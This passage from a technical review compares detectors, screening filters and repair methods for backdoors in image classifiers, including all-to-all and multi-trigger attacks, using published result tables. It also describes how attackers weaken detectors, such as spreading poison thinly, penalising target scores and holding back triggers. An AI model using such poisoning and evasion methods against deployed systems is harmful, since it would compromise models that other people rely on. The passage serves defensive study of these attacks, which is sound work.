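`threshold = Φ^-1(0.95^(1/N))`

Φ^-1 is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With three pairs outside the set, the threshold is about 2.1. In an all-to-all attack, the threshold is about 3.2 for ten classes, where 80 pairs are outside the set, and about 4.0 for 43 classes.

### What the theorem guarantees

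Xiang and colleagues support the transfer test with a theorem about ideal conditions. According to the theorem, a trigger that is optimal for one class pair in a set transfers as well as possible to the other pairs exactly when it is also optimal for the whole set.

If all the pairs in the set belong to a perfectly successful attack, the attacker's own trigger meets this condition. If a search recovers that trigger, the result will therefore transfer at least as well to another backdoored pair as to an ordinary one.

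The theorem doesn't give the size of the difference, and real searches don't recover the trigger perfectly. A search that uses only images of stop signs may find a pattern that works only on stop signs. The opposite error can occur with many images, when the search finds real features of the target class that transfer between ordinary pairs sharing that target. UMD therefore works better with few images per class, as long as there is more than one.

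### The cost of searching every pair

A classifier with K classes has K(K − 1) class pairs, and each needs its own search. Each trigger found this way has a transfer value for every other pair.

| Classes | Triggers to invert | Transfer values |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 8,010 |
| 43 | 1,806 | about 3.3 million |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | about 1 trillion |

On one graphics processor, UMD took about 0.3 hours to check a CIFAR-10 model, 2.5 hours for a traffic-sign model, and 4.3 hours for a model of Imagenette, which has ten easily recognised ImageNet classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels. At the Imagenette speed, inverting a trigger for every class pair in a 1,000-class model would take more than five years. Xiang and colleagues suggest borrowing faster search methods from other detectors.

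### How accurate UMD is

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on the same backdoored classifiers as Neural Cleanse. For each attack, there were usually ten classifiers with a patch and ten with the X-shaped pattern. The patches had random colours and positions, and measured 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10, 2 by 2 on the traffic signs and 8 by 8 on Imagenette. The tests included all-to-one attacks, all-to-all attacks and attacks on a limited number of randomly chosen class pairs.

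Of the five detectors compared with UMD, K-Arm was the most accurate on average. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*. The table shows the percentage of backdoored classifiers that each detector flagged. The last column gives the share of the attacker's class pairs that UMD identified in the classifiers it flagged.

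| Dataset | Attack | UMD | K-Arm | Class pairs found by UMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All-to-one | 90 | 100 | 93 |
| | 2 pairs | 90 | 90 | 92 |
| | 5 pairs | 95 | 70 | 100 |
| | 8 pairs | 85 | 65 | 88 |
| | All-to-all | 95 | 45 | 98 |
| German traffic signs | All-to-one | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| | 20 pairs | 80 | 95 | 72 |
| | 30 pairs | 90 | 85 | 83 |
| | 40 pairs | 90 | 80 | 79 |
| | All-to-all | 100 | 75 | 86 |
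| Imagenette | All-to-one | 90 | 90 | 96 |
| | 3 pairs | 75 | 60 | 87 |
| | 5 pairs | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| | 8 pairs | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| | All-to-all | 100 | 80 | 65 |

UMD's accuracy doesn't fall as the number of targets grows, and its lead is largest on the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10. K-Arm does better when there is only one target.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two detectors had different false alarm rates. Xiang and colleagues used their knowledge of which models were clean to set K-Arm's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5 per cent of them. UMD set its own threshold and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models on CIFAR-10, one of ten on the traffic signs and two of ten on Imagenette. Four false alarms in 30 models is above its 5 per cent target, though a detector with a true rate of 5 per cent would produce at least that many about 6 per cent of the time. A stricter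 setting removed both false alarms on Imagenette but lowered detection of the all-to-all attack from 100 to 80 per cent.

The table combines results for patches and the X-shaped pattern. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with only the X-shaped pattern, UMD flagged 38 of 40 classifiers with several class pairs. If these were the same classifiers as in the main experiment, UMD must have flagged 35 of the 40 with patches, including all ten with all-to-all patches. On Imagenette, Xiang and colleagues left out the patch attacks on eight pairs and on all ten classes because they mostly failed, so the results in those two rows come only from the X-shaped pattern.

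The same CIFAR-10 test shows why UMD needs the clustering step. A simpler version first looked for unusually small triggers, then kept those whose transfer to some other pair was among the highest. It flagged all 40 backdoored classifiers, but also six of the ten clean ones. UMD missed two backdoored classifiers but flagged only one clean one.

An attacker can make the pairs harder to identify by poisoning fewer images. With 1,500 poisoned images in an all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, UMD still flagged all ten models but identified 70 per cent of the pairs, down from 92 per cent with 3,000 images. Some pairs had a low ASR with 1,500 images, so their triggers were harder to tell from those of ordinary pairs.

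### Attacks that don't fit UMD's assumptions

Xiang and colleagues also tested UMD on attacks they call adaptive, with ten CIFAR-10 models for each attack. These are existing attacks that differ from the ones UMD was built for. None was optimised to defeat the transfer test, so the results don't show how UMD would perform against an attacker who tried to do that.

UMD flagged all ten models with an invisible trigger that varies from image to image, but only six of the ten with a clean-label attack. For a pattern blended over the whole image, it searched for a change in an internal layer instead of in the pixels, and flagged 90 per cent of the models for each of four mappings, from two class pairs to all-to-all.

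UMD flagged eight of ten models whose backdoor had a single class pair, even though UMD relies on a trigger transferring from one class pair to another. The classifiers had learned to connect the trigger with the target class, so the trigger also worked on images from classes that the attacker hadn't poisoned, in some cases with an ASR above 80 per cent. Xiang and colleagues call this collateral damage.

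An attacker could probably prevent it by adding stamped images of the other classes with their true labels. UMD might then miss the backdoor, as it might miss one that uses TrojAI's triggers for a single source class, but Xiang and colleagues didn't test this.

### One patch for each target

When each target has its own trigger, no single sticker works on every backdoored pair. Triggers inverted for Speed limit, the yellow sticker's target, should transfer to one another, as should those inverted for Keep right, the flower's target, but triggers from one group should transfer poorly to the other.

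Xiang and colleagues extended UMD to select several sets of class pairs and test each set against the pairs that aren't in any set. They trained ten CIFAR-10 models, each with three random patches that lead to three random targets. The extended version flagged all ten models and found 28 of the 30 triggers, but it also wrongly identified two other sets as backdoors.

The three targets in this test account for only 27 of the 90 class pairs, leaving 63 ordinary pairs for comparison. With a patch for each of the ten classes, every pair would be backdoored. The extended version selected five sets of at most ten pairs each, so at least 40 backdoored pairs would remain outside them. UMD would use these pairs to decide what size is normal, and masking would return, even if more sets were selected.

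### K-Arm: spending the search time where it helps

K-Arm aims to reduce the computation the search takes. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must choose between K slot machines, or one-armed bandits, without knowing which pays best. In K-Arm, each "arm" is one trigger search. A model with N classes has N possible searches for a trigger that works on every class and N(N − 1) for a trigger that works on one class pair, or N² in total.

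K-Arm first runs every search for two rounds. It then usually continues the search that looks most promising, judged by how fast the trigger has been shrinking and how small it is now. In 30 per cent of rounds it picks a search at random, so that it can still find the true target after a slow start. Shen and colleagues found that the true target had the smallest trigger in only 60 to 70 per cent of backdoored models after the first two rounds, though this share eventually reached about 90 per cent.

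A check that takes less compute can make most searches unnecessary. Poisoning tends to raise the target's score even on clean images of the source class, so K-Arm searches a class pair only if the target's score is among the top quarter of classes for at least 90 per cent of the source images.

K-Arm also accounts for natural resemblance between classes. If two signs look alike, a small pattern can turn either into the other, whereas a backdoor from Stop to Speed limit lets a small pattern make only that change. K-Arm therefore searches for a trigger in both directions and favours class pairs whose two results differ greatly.

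Shen and colleagues tested K-Arm on models from the first four rounds of TrojAI, using patch-like polygon triggers. With both additions, K-Arm classified 89 to 91 per cent of models correctly in rounds two to four and took about 200 to 340 seconds per model on average. Without the two-way check, its accuracy was 75 to 80 per cent. Neural Cleanse took more than 30,000 seconds per model.

K-Arm made no mistakes on 13 1,000-class ImageNet models, six of which had a backdoor for particular source classes. It took about 4,000 seconds per model, which is far more practical than searching all 999,000 class pairs.

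Some TrojAI models had several backdoors, but Shen and colleagues don't report results for them separately, so the best evidence on how K-Arm handles several targets is the comparison with UMD. K-Arm did better there than one might expect from a method built for one target. Xiang and colleagues suggest this is because an all-to-all attack contains many one-pair backdoors, which K-Arm is good at finding.

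K-Arm also avoids masking, because it compares its smallest trigger with a fixed size limit instead of with the model's other triggers. For TrojAI, Shen and colleagues set the limit at 300 after tuning on 40 models known to be clean or backdoored. A defender without such models has to guess the limit. K-Arm stops once it finds a small enough trigger, so it can show that a model has a backdoor without listing all the targets.

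The two-way check could fail when both directions have backdoors. The optimised CIFAR-10 mapping described earlier swaps classes in pairs, so one trigger turns aeroplanes into dogs and dogs into aeroplanes. Small triggers would exist in both directions, just as they do for two classes that look alike. The same happens when each class has its own patch. The usual next-class rule doesn't cause this problem with three or more classes, because the reverse pairs aren't part of the attack.

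An attacker can also target the check K-Arm uses to drop unpromising searches. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with a penalty on high target-class scores for clean images. A moderate penalty lowered K-Arm's detection rate from 100 to 70 per cent and clean accuracy from 80.0 to 71.4 per cent. A stronger penalty lowered detection to 40 per cent and clean accuracy to 65.5 per cent. An owner would probably notice these losses of accuracy.

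### Testing each target class by itself

A detector can avoid masking if it never compares one class with another. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) presents such a method for classifiers with only two classes. Neural Cleanse can't work with two classes because the median of the two trigger sizes lies halfway between them. Both are then equally far from the median, so the anomaly index is about 0.67 whatever the sizes.

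The method measures transfer between images instead of between class pairs. To test whether class t is a target, it takes a clean image from another class and finds the smallest pattern that makes the model output t. It then stamps the pattern on the other clean images and records which of them the model also classifies as t.

A single search might miss a pattern that transfers well, so the method repeats the search from random starting points until four searches in a row add no new images. The expected transferability (ET) of the class is the average share of images that change.

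A minimal pattern for one image should rarely work on another if the class has no backdoor, because each image needs its own small change. But if the attacker has planted a patch, the search can find it from any image, and the patch will work on nearly all the others.

The method flags a class if its ET is above one half. That threshold comes from the following identity:

`ET = 1/2 + (P_both - P_neither) / 2`

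For two random images, P_both is the probability that each image's pattern works on the other image, and P_neither is the probability that neither pattern works on the other image. In the remaining cases, transfer works in only one direction, so these cases count for half. ET therefore exceeds one half exactly when P_both is greater than P_neither. Unlike a size limit, this threshold doesn't depend on the size of the images.

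Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested patches on 105 two-class problems from four datasets. In 85 of them, both classes were targets and each had its own patch. The method found both targets in 84 of these, using 20 clean images per class. It wrongly flagged 14 of 145 clean classifiers, or about 10 per cent.

For more classes, the method groups all classes except t together and tests each possible t separately. The next table gives the highest ET of any class in each model:

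| Dataset | One target attack | Two attacks | Three attacks | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.004 |

The threshold separated all nine backdoored models from the three clean ones, and adding attacks didn't consistently lower the values. But each cell in the table covers a single model, and the triggers were faint patterns added to the image, not patches. Also, the highest value shows only that the method found at least one target.

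Because the method tests each class separately, it should still work when every class has its own patch, which is where UMD runs out of ordinary pairs. It should do badly on an all-to-all attack, though, for the same reason as Neural Cleanse: with ten classes, the sticker sends only one of the other nine to a given target. Two random images from those nine both belong to that class only about 1 per cent of the time, so the sticker adds very little to ET. (With two classes the problem doesn't arise, because each target has only one possible source.)

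A defender could therefore run both methods, UMD to detect a shared trigger and ET to detect a separate trigger for each target, but this would cause more false alarms. These predictions are based on how the methods work, and neither paper reports testing them.

### Four detectors on models with ten triggers

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* tests four detectors on its ten-trigger CIFAR-10 models with parallel poisoning: Neural Cleanse, UMD, MM-BD and RNP-U. MM-BD measures how far the classifier's score for one class can rise above the scores of all the others, and treats an unusually large margin as a sign of a backdoor. It doesn't invert triggers. RNP-U makes the network unlearn the features of clean images, then looks for backdoor features in what remains.

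The comparison uses the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

All four detectors did well when the ten triggers shared one target. Their AUROC was nearly 50 per cent lower with all-to-all labels and about 40 per cent lower with random targets. A 50 per cent drop from an AUROC close to 1 would leave a detector no better than guessing. RNP-U did best throughout, but none of the four could identify the target labels in the all-to-all and random-target models.

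The Neural Cleanse result is expected given its design. The researchers plotted the size of the inverted trigger for each class and found no consistent pattern in either setting.

A different explanation for RNP-U's weakness with all-to-all labels is that unlearning the ordinary features may also damage the backdoor, which depends on them. The researchers don't test this.

UMD assumes that one trigger works on all the backdoored pairs, but these models contain ten triggers of very different kinds. This may explain why UMD did poorly here, even though Xiang and colleagues report that it detects 95 per cent of all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10.

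With random targets, this difference could easily explain the result. Independent draws would give about 6.5 different targets, as estimated earlier, so about 59 of the 90 class pairs would have backdoors. UMD's set might contain the nine pairs that lead to one target, but about 50 of the 81 pairs outside it would still have backdoors, so a small trigger would look normal. The extended version of UMD, which selects several sets, might do better.

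The all-to-all result is harder to explain this way, because all ten triggers follow the same next-class rule. Even if UMD recovered the checkerboard for one pair and the single pixel for another, each should work on all ten pairs. But the search may combine fragments of several triggers into a pattern that works on cats but not on ships, which would lower the transfer.

The triggers may also have been too weak for UMD's search. In the ten-trigger ResNet-18 with all-to-all labels, even the most effective trigger, the checkerboard, had an attack success rate (ASR) below the 90 per cent that UMD requires by default, so the search would have had to find a trigger stronger than the attacker's own. This can't be the whole explanation, since UMD flagged nine of the ten all-to-all models with Xiang and colleagues' X-shaped trigger, which had an average ASR of only 87.3 per cent.

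Running UMD on the same network with one of the ten triggers at a time, under the same next-class rule, would help distinguish these causes. If UMD detected the checkerboard alone but missed it among the other nine, the mixture of triggers would be the cause. If it also missed the checkerboard alone, the cause would more likely be the training or the detector's settings.

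## Do image screening, data filtering and model repair still work?

A defender who can't identify the target classes can still try to screen images before the classifier labels them, find poisoned images in the training data, or remove the backdoor by changing the model's weights.

Some of these defences still work when a backdoor has several targets. Image screening can handle many targets if each trigger works regardless of the object in the image, but it fails on an all-to-all attack. Data filtering works well on an all-to-all attack if each class contains enough poisoned images. Model repair has mixed results, only partly because of the number of targets.

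### Screening by blending images

The defence in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) relies on the attacker's main advantage, which is that an ordinary trigger produces the target class whatever else is in the picture. The trigger should therefore still produce that class after a large change to the picture.

STRIP makes many copies of each incoming image and blends each copy with a different clean image. The classifier then computes the class probabilities y_1 to y_M for each copy, and STRIP calculates their entropy:

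`H = -(y_1 * log2(y_1) + ... + y_M * log2(y_M))`

The entropy is 0 if the classifier gives one class a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each. STRIP averages the entropy over all copies and rejects the image if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold using only clean images, for example so that 1 per cent of them are rejected.

This formula measures how uncertain the classifier's prediction is for each copy, not how much the predictions differ between copies. The entropy would also be near 0 if the classifier predicted a different class for every copy with high confidence. The test works because predictions for a blend of two objects are usually uncertain.

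The table shows what could happen to a stop sign blended equally with a no-entry sign, using invented probabilities and the backdoors from the earlier traffic-sign example:

| Patch on the stop sign | Probabilities for the blend | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stop 50%, No entry 50% | 1 bit |
| Yellow sticker, all-to-one | Speed limit 100% | 0 bits |
| Flower, one trigger per target | Keep right 100% | 0 bits |
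| Yellow sticker, all-to-all | Speed limit 50%, Keep right 50% | 1 bit |

With one trigger per target, each patch still overrides the object, so STRIP can be used without knowing how many targets there are. In the all-to-all attack, the patch shifts both possible answers for a blended image to the next class, so the classifier's prediction stays as uncertain as it was without the patch.

The measured results mostly agree with this:

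| Test | Clean images rejected (%) | Stamped images missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine-pixel square, one target | 1 | 1.85 |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger, one target | 1 | 0 |
| German traffic signs, small trigger, one target | 1 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ten triggers, one shared target | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ten triggers, ten targets | 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
| MNIST, all-to-all | 5 | 98.39 |
| German traffic signs, sticky note, one target | 5 | 90.28 |
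| ImageNet-1K, 1,000 coded patches, 1,000 targets | 10 | 39 |

The first five results come from Gao and colleagues, who state that STRIP always misses fewer than 1 per cent of stamped images when it rejects 1 per cent of clean ones. However, their table shows a higher miss rate for the MNIST square. In their ten-target test, every class was a target, and the triggers were shaped like the digits 0 to 9, each with an ASR of 100 per cent. In the earlier tests, Neural Cleanse could handle backdoors in at most about 37 per cent of the classes.

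They didn't test an all-to-all attack, but they compared all-to-all triggers to triggers that work only on certain source classes, and warned that STRIP might miss the latter. When they tested a trigger of the latter kind, stamped images tended to have a different entropy from clean ones, but a defender would need examples of stamped images to use this difference.

Veldanda and colleagues tested STRIP on the all-to-all attack, and it missed 98.39 per cent of the stamped digits. Rejecting 5 per cent of images at random would have missed only 95 per cent. STRIP did almost as badly in their test with the sticky note on traffic signs, although that attack had only one target class. The note's position varied from image to image, but the experiment doesn't show whether that caused the failure.

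Their face classifiers test the effect of the number of targets more directly. When lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses shared one target, STRIP missed 11 per cent of the lipstick images, 53.7 per cent of the eyebrow highlighter images and 4.9 per cent of the sunglasses images. With a separate target for each, it missed 14.1, 44.3 and 3 per cent. The kind of trigger affected the miss rate much more than the number of targets did.

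The last result in the table is for the Universal Backdoor, whose patches encode features of their target classes. Schneider and colleagues considered using STRIP to clean a training set. If it wrongly rejected 10 per cent of the good images in ImageNet-1K, it would discard about 128,000 of them and still leave 39 per cent of the poisoned ones. Perhaps STRIP misses these because blending changes the apparent colour of some squares, so the classifier confuses a patch with one for a similar class. Schneider and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

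### Filtering the training data

A defender who trains the model can examine the poisoned images themselves. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for them within one labelled class at a time. Their method, activation clustering, has four steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training image.
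2. Take the images of one class and compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
3. Split these images into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Decide whether either group is poisoned, then repeat for the next class.

K-means always returns two groups, even for a clean class, so deciding whether one of them is poisoned takes a separate test. The most reliable test is to train a new network without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. The new network mostly gives clean images the label they already had and poisoned images the label of their source class.

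Chen and colleagues first tested activation clustering on an all-to-all attack. They stamped a small pattern on MNIST digits and labelled each stamped image as the next digit. With 10 per cent of each class poisoned, the method put 99.97 per cent of images in the correct group. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are poisoned with the share of poisoned images that are flagged, was 99.96 per cent. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an accuracy of 58.61 per cent and an F1 score of 15.80 per cent.

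This method is well suited to detecting an all-to-all attack. The images labelled 4 include real fours and threes stamped with the trigger. The network has to recognise a stamped three as a three before it can shift the label to 4, so the two groups should have different activations. The method examines each class separately, so ten poisoned classes are no harder to detect than one.

Chen and colleagues also repaired a model by correcting the labels of the poisoned images and continuing to train the model on them. In a model trained with 33 per cent poison, the error rate for each digit on a mixture of clean and stamped test images fell from between 31 and 36 per cent to at most 1.6 per cent.

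Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine each class separately, but give every image a score instead of splitting the class into groups:

`score_i = ((R(x_i) - R_mean) · v)^2`

R(x_i) is the list of internal features that the network computes for image i, and R_mean is the average of these features over the image's class. The vector v is the direction in which the features of that class vary most. If poisoned images lie far from the clean ones, v should point roughly from one group to the other, so the poisoned images get high scores. The defender removes 1.5 times as many images as are expected to be poisoned, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

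Tran and colleagues' filtering calculation doesn't require a single target class, but they tested it only against attacks on a single class pair in CIFAR-10. When they added 500 poisoned images to the target class, at most seven remained after filtering. With 250, as many as 57 remained in one test, but the network then trained on the filtered data had an ASR of only 2 per cent.

Both filters depend on how the trigger affects the network's features. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned images don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Activation clustering could have a different problem when several triggers share one target. The target class would then contain several groups of poisoned images, and splitting it in two might isolate only some of them. Chen and colleagues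 tested the method on poison from several source classes, but not with several triggers.

### When the poison is spread thinly

Suppose an attacker poisons 500 CIFAR-10 images. In an all-to-one attack, they all get the same label and make up about 9 per cent of that class. In an all-to-all attack, or one with a separate trigger for each of the ten target classes, each class gets only 50 poisoned images, which make up about 1 per cent of the class.

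The difference matters for spectral signatures because the filter looks for the direction with the most variation. If ε is the share of poison in a class and d is the distance between the average clean and poisoned features, the poison adds this much variance along the line between them:

`ε * (1 - ε) * d^2`

For example, d might be 9 in units where the natural variance is at most 1 in every direction. Poison that makes up 9 per cent of the class then adds about 6.7 to the variance, far more than the natural variation. At 1 per cent, it adds only 0.8, so the direction with the most variation may reflect a natural difference, such as the one between large and small dogs.

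Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the groups if:

`d^2 ≥ 6 * σ^2 / ε`

Here σ² is an upper limit on the natural variance, which is 1 in the example. The filter is therefore guaranteed to work if the distance is at least about 8 when the poison makes up 9 per cent of a class, or about 24 when it makes up 1 per cent. For a Universal Backdoor with two poisoned images in each ImageNet-1K class, the guarantee requires a distance of about 62. The filter might still work at shorter distances.

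Spreading poisoned images thinly across classes also makes it harder to choose how many images to remove. A defender who knows only that at most 500 images are poisoned must allow for all 500 being in one class. Removing 1.5 times that number from every class would discard 7,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

Activation clustering has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues tested it with at least 10 per cent of a class poisoned, and clean classes naturally split into groups as uneven as 70 and 30 per cent. If only two of a class's roughly 1,280 images are poisoned, k-means will probably split the class by some natural difference instead of separating out the poisoned images. None of the work covered here tests either filter on the Universal Backdoor.

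Some filters are designed for attacks with a single target class. SPECTRE, a later method based on robust statistics, removes images from only one class. Schneider and colleagues point out that it could therefore remove at most 0.1 per cent of the poison from a 1,000-class attack. The remaining poison would help keep the backdoor working for the cleaned class, because the coded patches for different classes share squares.

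### How repair methods work

A user who has only the trained model can try to change its weights. The simplest method is fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of clean images. These images never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning changes the network's response to it only as a side effect.

Fine-pruning removes units that are inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy. It works best if the backdoor has its own units. That is possible even in an all-to-all attack, because the patch detector can be separate from the units that recognise objects. But Veldanda and colleagues found several models in which clean and stamped images activated the same units.

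Adversarial neuron pruning removes units that cause many errors when their weights change slightly. Neural attention distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model to serve as a teacher, then trains the original to match the teacher's internal activations. If the teacher still has the backdoor, the original may keep it too.

A defender can also unlearn an inverted trigger by retraining the model on images that carry it but keep their true labels. This weakens the model's response to that pattern, but not necessarily to a second patch that activates other units. The nine white squares described earlier took three rounds to remove.

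### Five repairs on ten triggers

*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* tests five repair methods on CIFAR-10 models with ten triggers. The total poison rate is 10 per cent, or 1 per cent per trigger, and the defender has 500 clean images. One of these methods, the Anti-Backdoor Model, uses the interaction between triggers.

The table gives the average remaining ASR of the ten triggers in per cent, and the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points:

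| Repair method | ASR, all-to-one | ASR, all-to-all | ASR, random targets | Loss, all-to-one | Loss, all-to-all | Loss, random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 82.5 | 88.3 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | 79.9 | 70.3 | 86.3 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1 | 64.3 | 80.1 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Neural attention distillation | 30.8 | 53.5 | 62.9 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 9.7 | 67.5 | 79.1 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
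| Anti-Backdoor Model | 23.7 | 49.3 | 68.1 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Adversarial neuron pruning was the most effective method when the triggers shared a target, but one of the weaker ones otherwise. The same ten triggers were present each time, so the number of triggers can't explain the difference.

In the all-to-all model, this pruning seems to have left the patch backdoors intact. An all-to-all attack depends on recognising the object, so a repair that lowers clean accuracy should also lower the ASR, even if the network still detects the patch perfectly. Clean accuracy fell from 93.44 to 86.60 per cent. Lowering each patch's ASR by the same proportion gives almost exactly the measured result:

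| Patch | ASR before pruning | ASR expected from the accuracy loss alone | ASR after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | 77.8 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| BadNets checkerboard | 81.0 | 75.1 | 74.2 |
| Trojan | 82.6 | 76.6 | 77.1 |

With one shared target, the same method reduced these patches' success rates to 0, 1.1 and 2.2 per cent. Perhaps triggers with a shared target also share units, so removing a few units disables most triggers. That could explain why pruning also failed with random targets, where the network doesn't need to recognise the object. The researchers don't test this explanation.

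Pruning strengthened some triggers. With random targets, the ASR of the BadNets checkerboard rose from 55.7 to 65.5 per cent, and that of Adv, its altered copy, rose from 39.4 to 83.6 per cent. The two patches have different targets, so their ASRs could add up to only about 100 per cent if the network couldn't distinguish them. After pruning they add up to 149 per cent, so the network must often distinguish them. This complicates the earlier explanation that the network confuses the two patches, although pruning may have changed how it responds to each.

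The paper's text and table disagree in places. The remaining ASR for the Anti-Backdoor Model on the all-to-all attack is about 58.7 per cent in the text but 49.30 per cent in the table, the figure used here. According to the text, no method fully eliminates any trigger, but the table shows an ASR of 0 for the single pixel after adversarial neuron pruning with one target. Several of the table's averages for fine-tuning and the Anti-Backdoor Model differ by up to about two points from the mean of the ten values above them.

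The distillation result for random targets needs more caution. Four of its ten values match the fine-pruning values to two decimal places, and three others differ only in their first digit. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree this closely, so the table may contain a copying error.

The researchers also report preliminary tests of combined methods, which use unlearning to expose the backdoor and then a second method to remove it. They claim an ASR of at most 3 per cent with clean accuracy above 90 per cent, but they give no table and don't specify the labelling rule. The rule matters because adversarial neuron pruning alone already came fairly close to that ASR with one target.

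### Repairing a model with 1,000 targets

Schneider and colleagues tested four repair methods on the Universal Backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-1K. The defender had about 12,800 clean images, or 1 per cent of the dataset, and stopped any repair that lowered clean accuracy by more than 2 per cent. The table gives the ASR in per cent:

| Patches | Poisoned images | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | Distillation |
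|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded | 2,000 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 | 70.1 | 73.9 |
| Coded | 5,000 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Coded | 8,000 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.3 |
| Random | 8,000 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 98.0 | 99.9 |

No method removed more than 10 points, and the repairs had almost no effect on the models with more poisoned images. Even in the model with only 2,000 poisoned images, fine-tuning needed about 40 per cent of the clean training set to remove the backdoor completely. That is 512,466 images, more than most defenders could check.

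The number of targets explains the failure of Neural Cleanse better than that of the other three methods, which don't search for a target. Neural Cleanse looks for one unusual class and unlearns its pattern, but here every class has its own patch. Schneider and colleagues add that earlier work also found backdoors in ImageNet-1K models hard to remove, so the dataset and the limit on accuracy loss may explain much of the result. Repairing a model with one trigger under the same conditions would help to separate these causes.

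The fine-pruning test was also very mild. The text gives a pruning rate of 0.1 per cent, chosen because higher rates reduced accuracy too much, but the table of settings lists 10 per cent. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 filters, so pruning 0.1 per cent would remove at most one filter.

### Learning the trigger from attacked images

NNoculation, a defence by Veldanda and colleagues, does not search for a target class. Before deployment, its first stage retrains the model on clean images and on noisy copies with 10 to 60 per cent of their pixels replaced. It uses the highest learning rate that keeps the drop in accuracy on clean images within a set limit, here 3 percentage points. Retraining usually weakens the backdoor without removing it.

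The second stage runs both the original and retrained models on each image. If their predictions differ, the system sets the image aside as a possible attack. Once it has 200 such images, it trains a CycleGAN, a network that learns to convert images from one collection into the style of another. The CycleGAN learns to add the trigger to clean images, and the defender retrains both models on the resulting images with their true labels.

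Disagreement between the original and retrained models can reveal an attack whatever the target class is. In an all-to-all attack, for example, the original model might label a 3 stamped with the trigger as a 4, while the retrained model correctly labels it as a 3.

The next table compares the remaining ASR in per cent after different repairs. Where there are three values, they are for lipstick, eyebrow highlighter and sunglasses.

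| Backdoor | Before repair | Fine-pruning | Neural Cleanse | NNoculation, first stage | NNoculation, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-all, MNIST | 95.91 | 2.17 | failed | 0 | 0 |
| Three triggers, one target | 92.2, 92.2, 100 | 0, 2, 68.3 | 0, 0, 8.7 | 36.5, 3.1, 0 | 1.86, 0, 0 |
| Three triggers, three targets | 91.5, 91.4, 100 | 2.2, 13.8, 0 | 30.8, 0, 95.7 | 30, 7.1, 13.6 | 0, 0, 1.2 |
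| Two patches that work only together | 99.9 | 42.28 | 99.82 | 4.36 | 2.31 |

The MNIST result shows that repair, even by fine-pruning, can remove an all-to-all backdoor. But this model had only one trigger, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the defender had 4,500 clean images, nine times as many as in the ten-trigger experiment. Fine-pruning also lowered clean accuracy from 97.76 to 91.31 per cent, while NNoculation lowered it to 96.21 per cent.

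In the other three tests, Veldanda and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the target classes. Even with this help, it barely weakened the sunglasses trigger when the three triggers had separate targets. When the triggers shared one target, unlearning worked much better on all of them except eyebrow highlighter, which it removed in both cases. Fine-pruning worked better against sunglasses when the targets were separate, so separate targets don't make every repair harder.

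NNoculation was the only method that reduced the ASR of every trigger in the table to below 3 per cent. It lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points for the three triggers with one target and 4.5 points for those with three targets. These tests assumed that 20 per cent of incoming images carried a trigger. In a separate test with sunglasses as the only trigger, NNoculation's second stage brought the ASR close to zero only when more than about 4 per cent of the input images carried the trigger.

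An attacker with several triggers could also hold one back until after the repair. Veldanda and colleagues tested this with an attacker who used lipstick and eyebrow highlighter first and held back sunglasses. The first round of second-stage retraining reduced the attack success rate to 0 for lipstick and eyebrow highlighter, and from 13.77 to 6.67 per cent for sunglasses. After the attacker switched to sunglasses, another round reduced that trigger's success rate to 0 as well.
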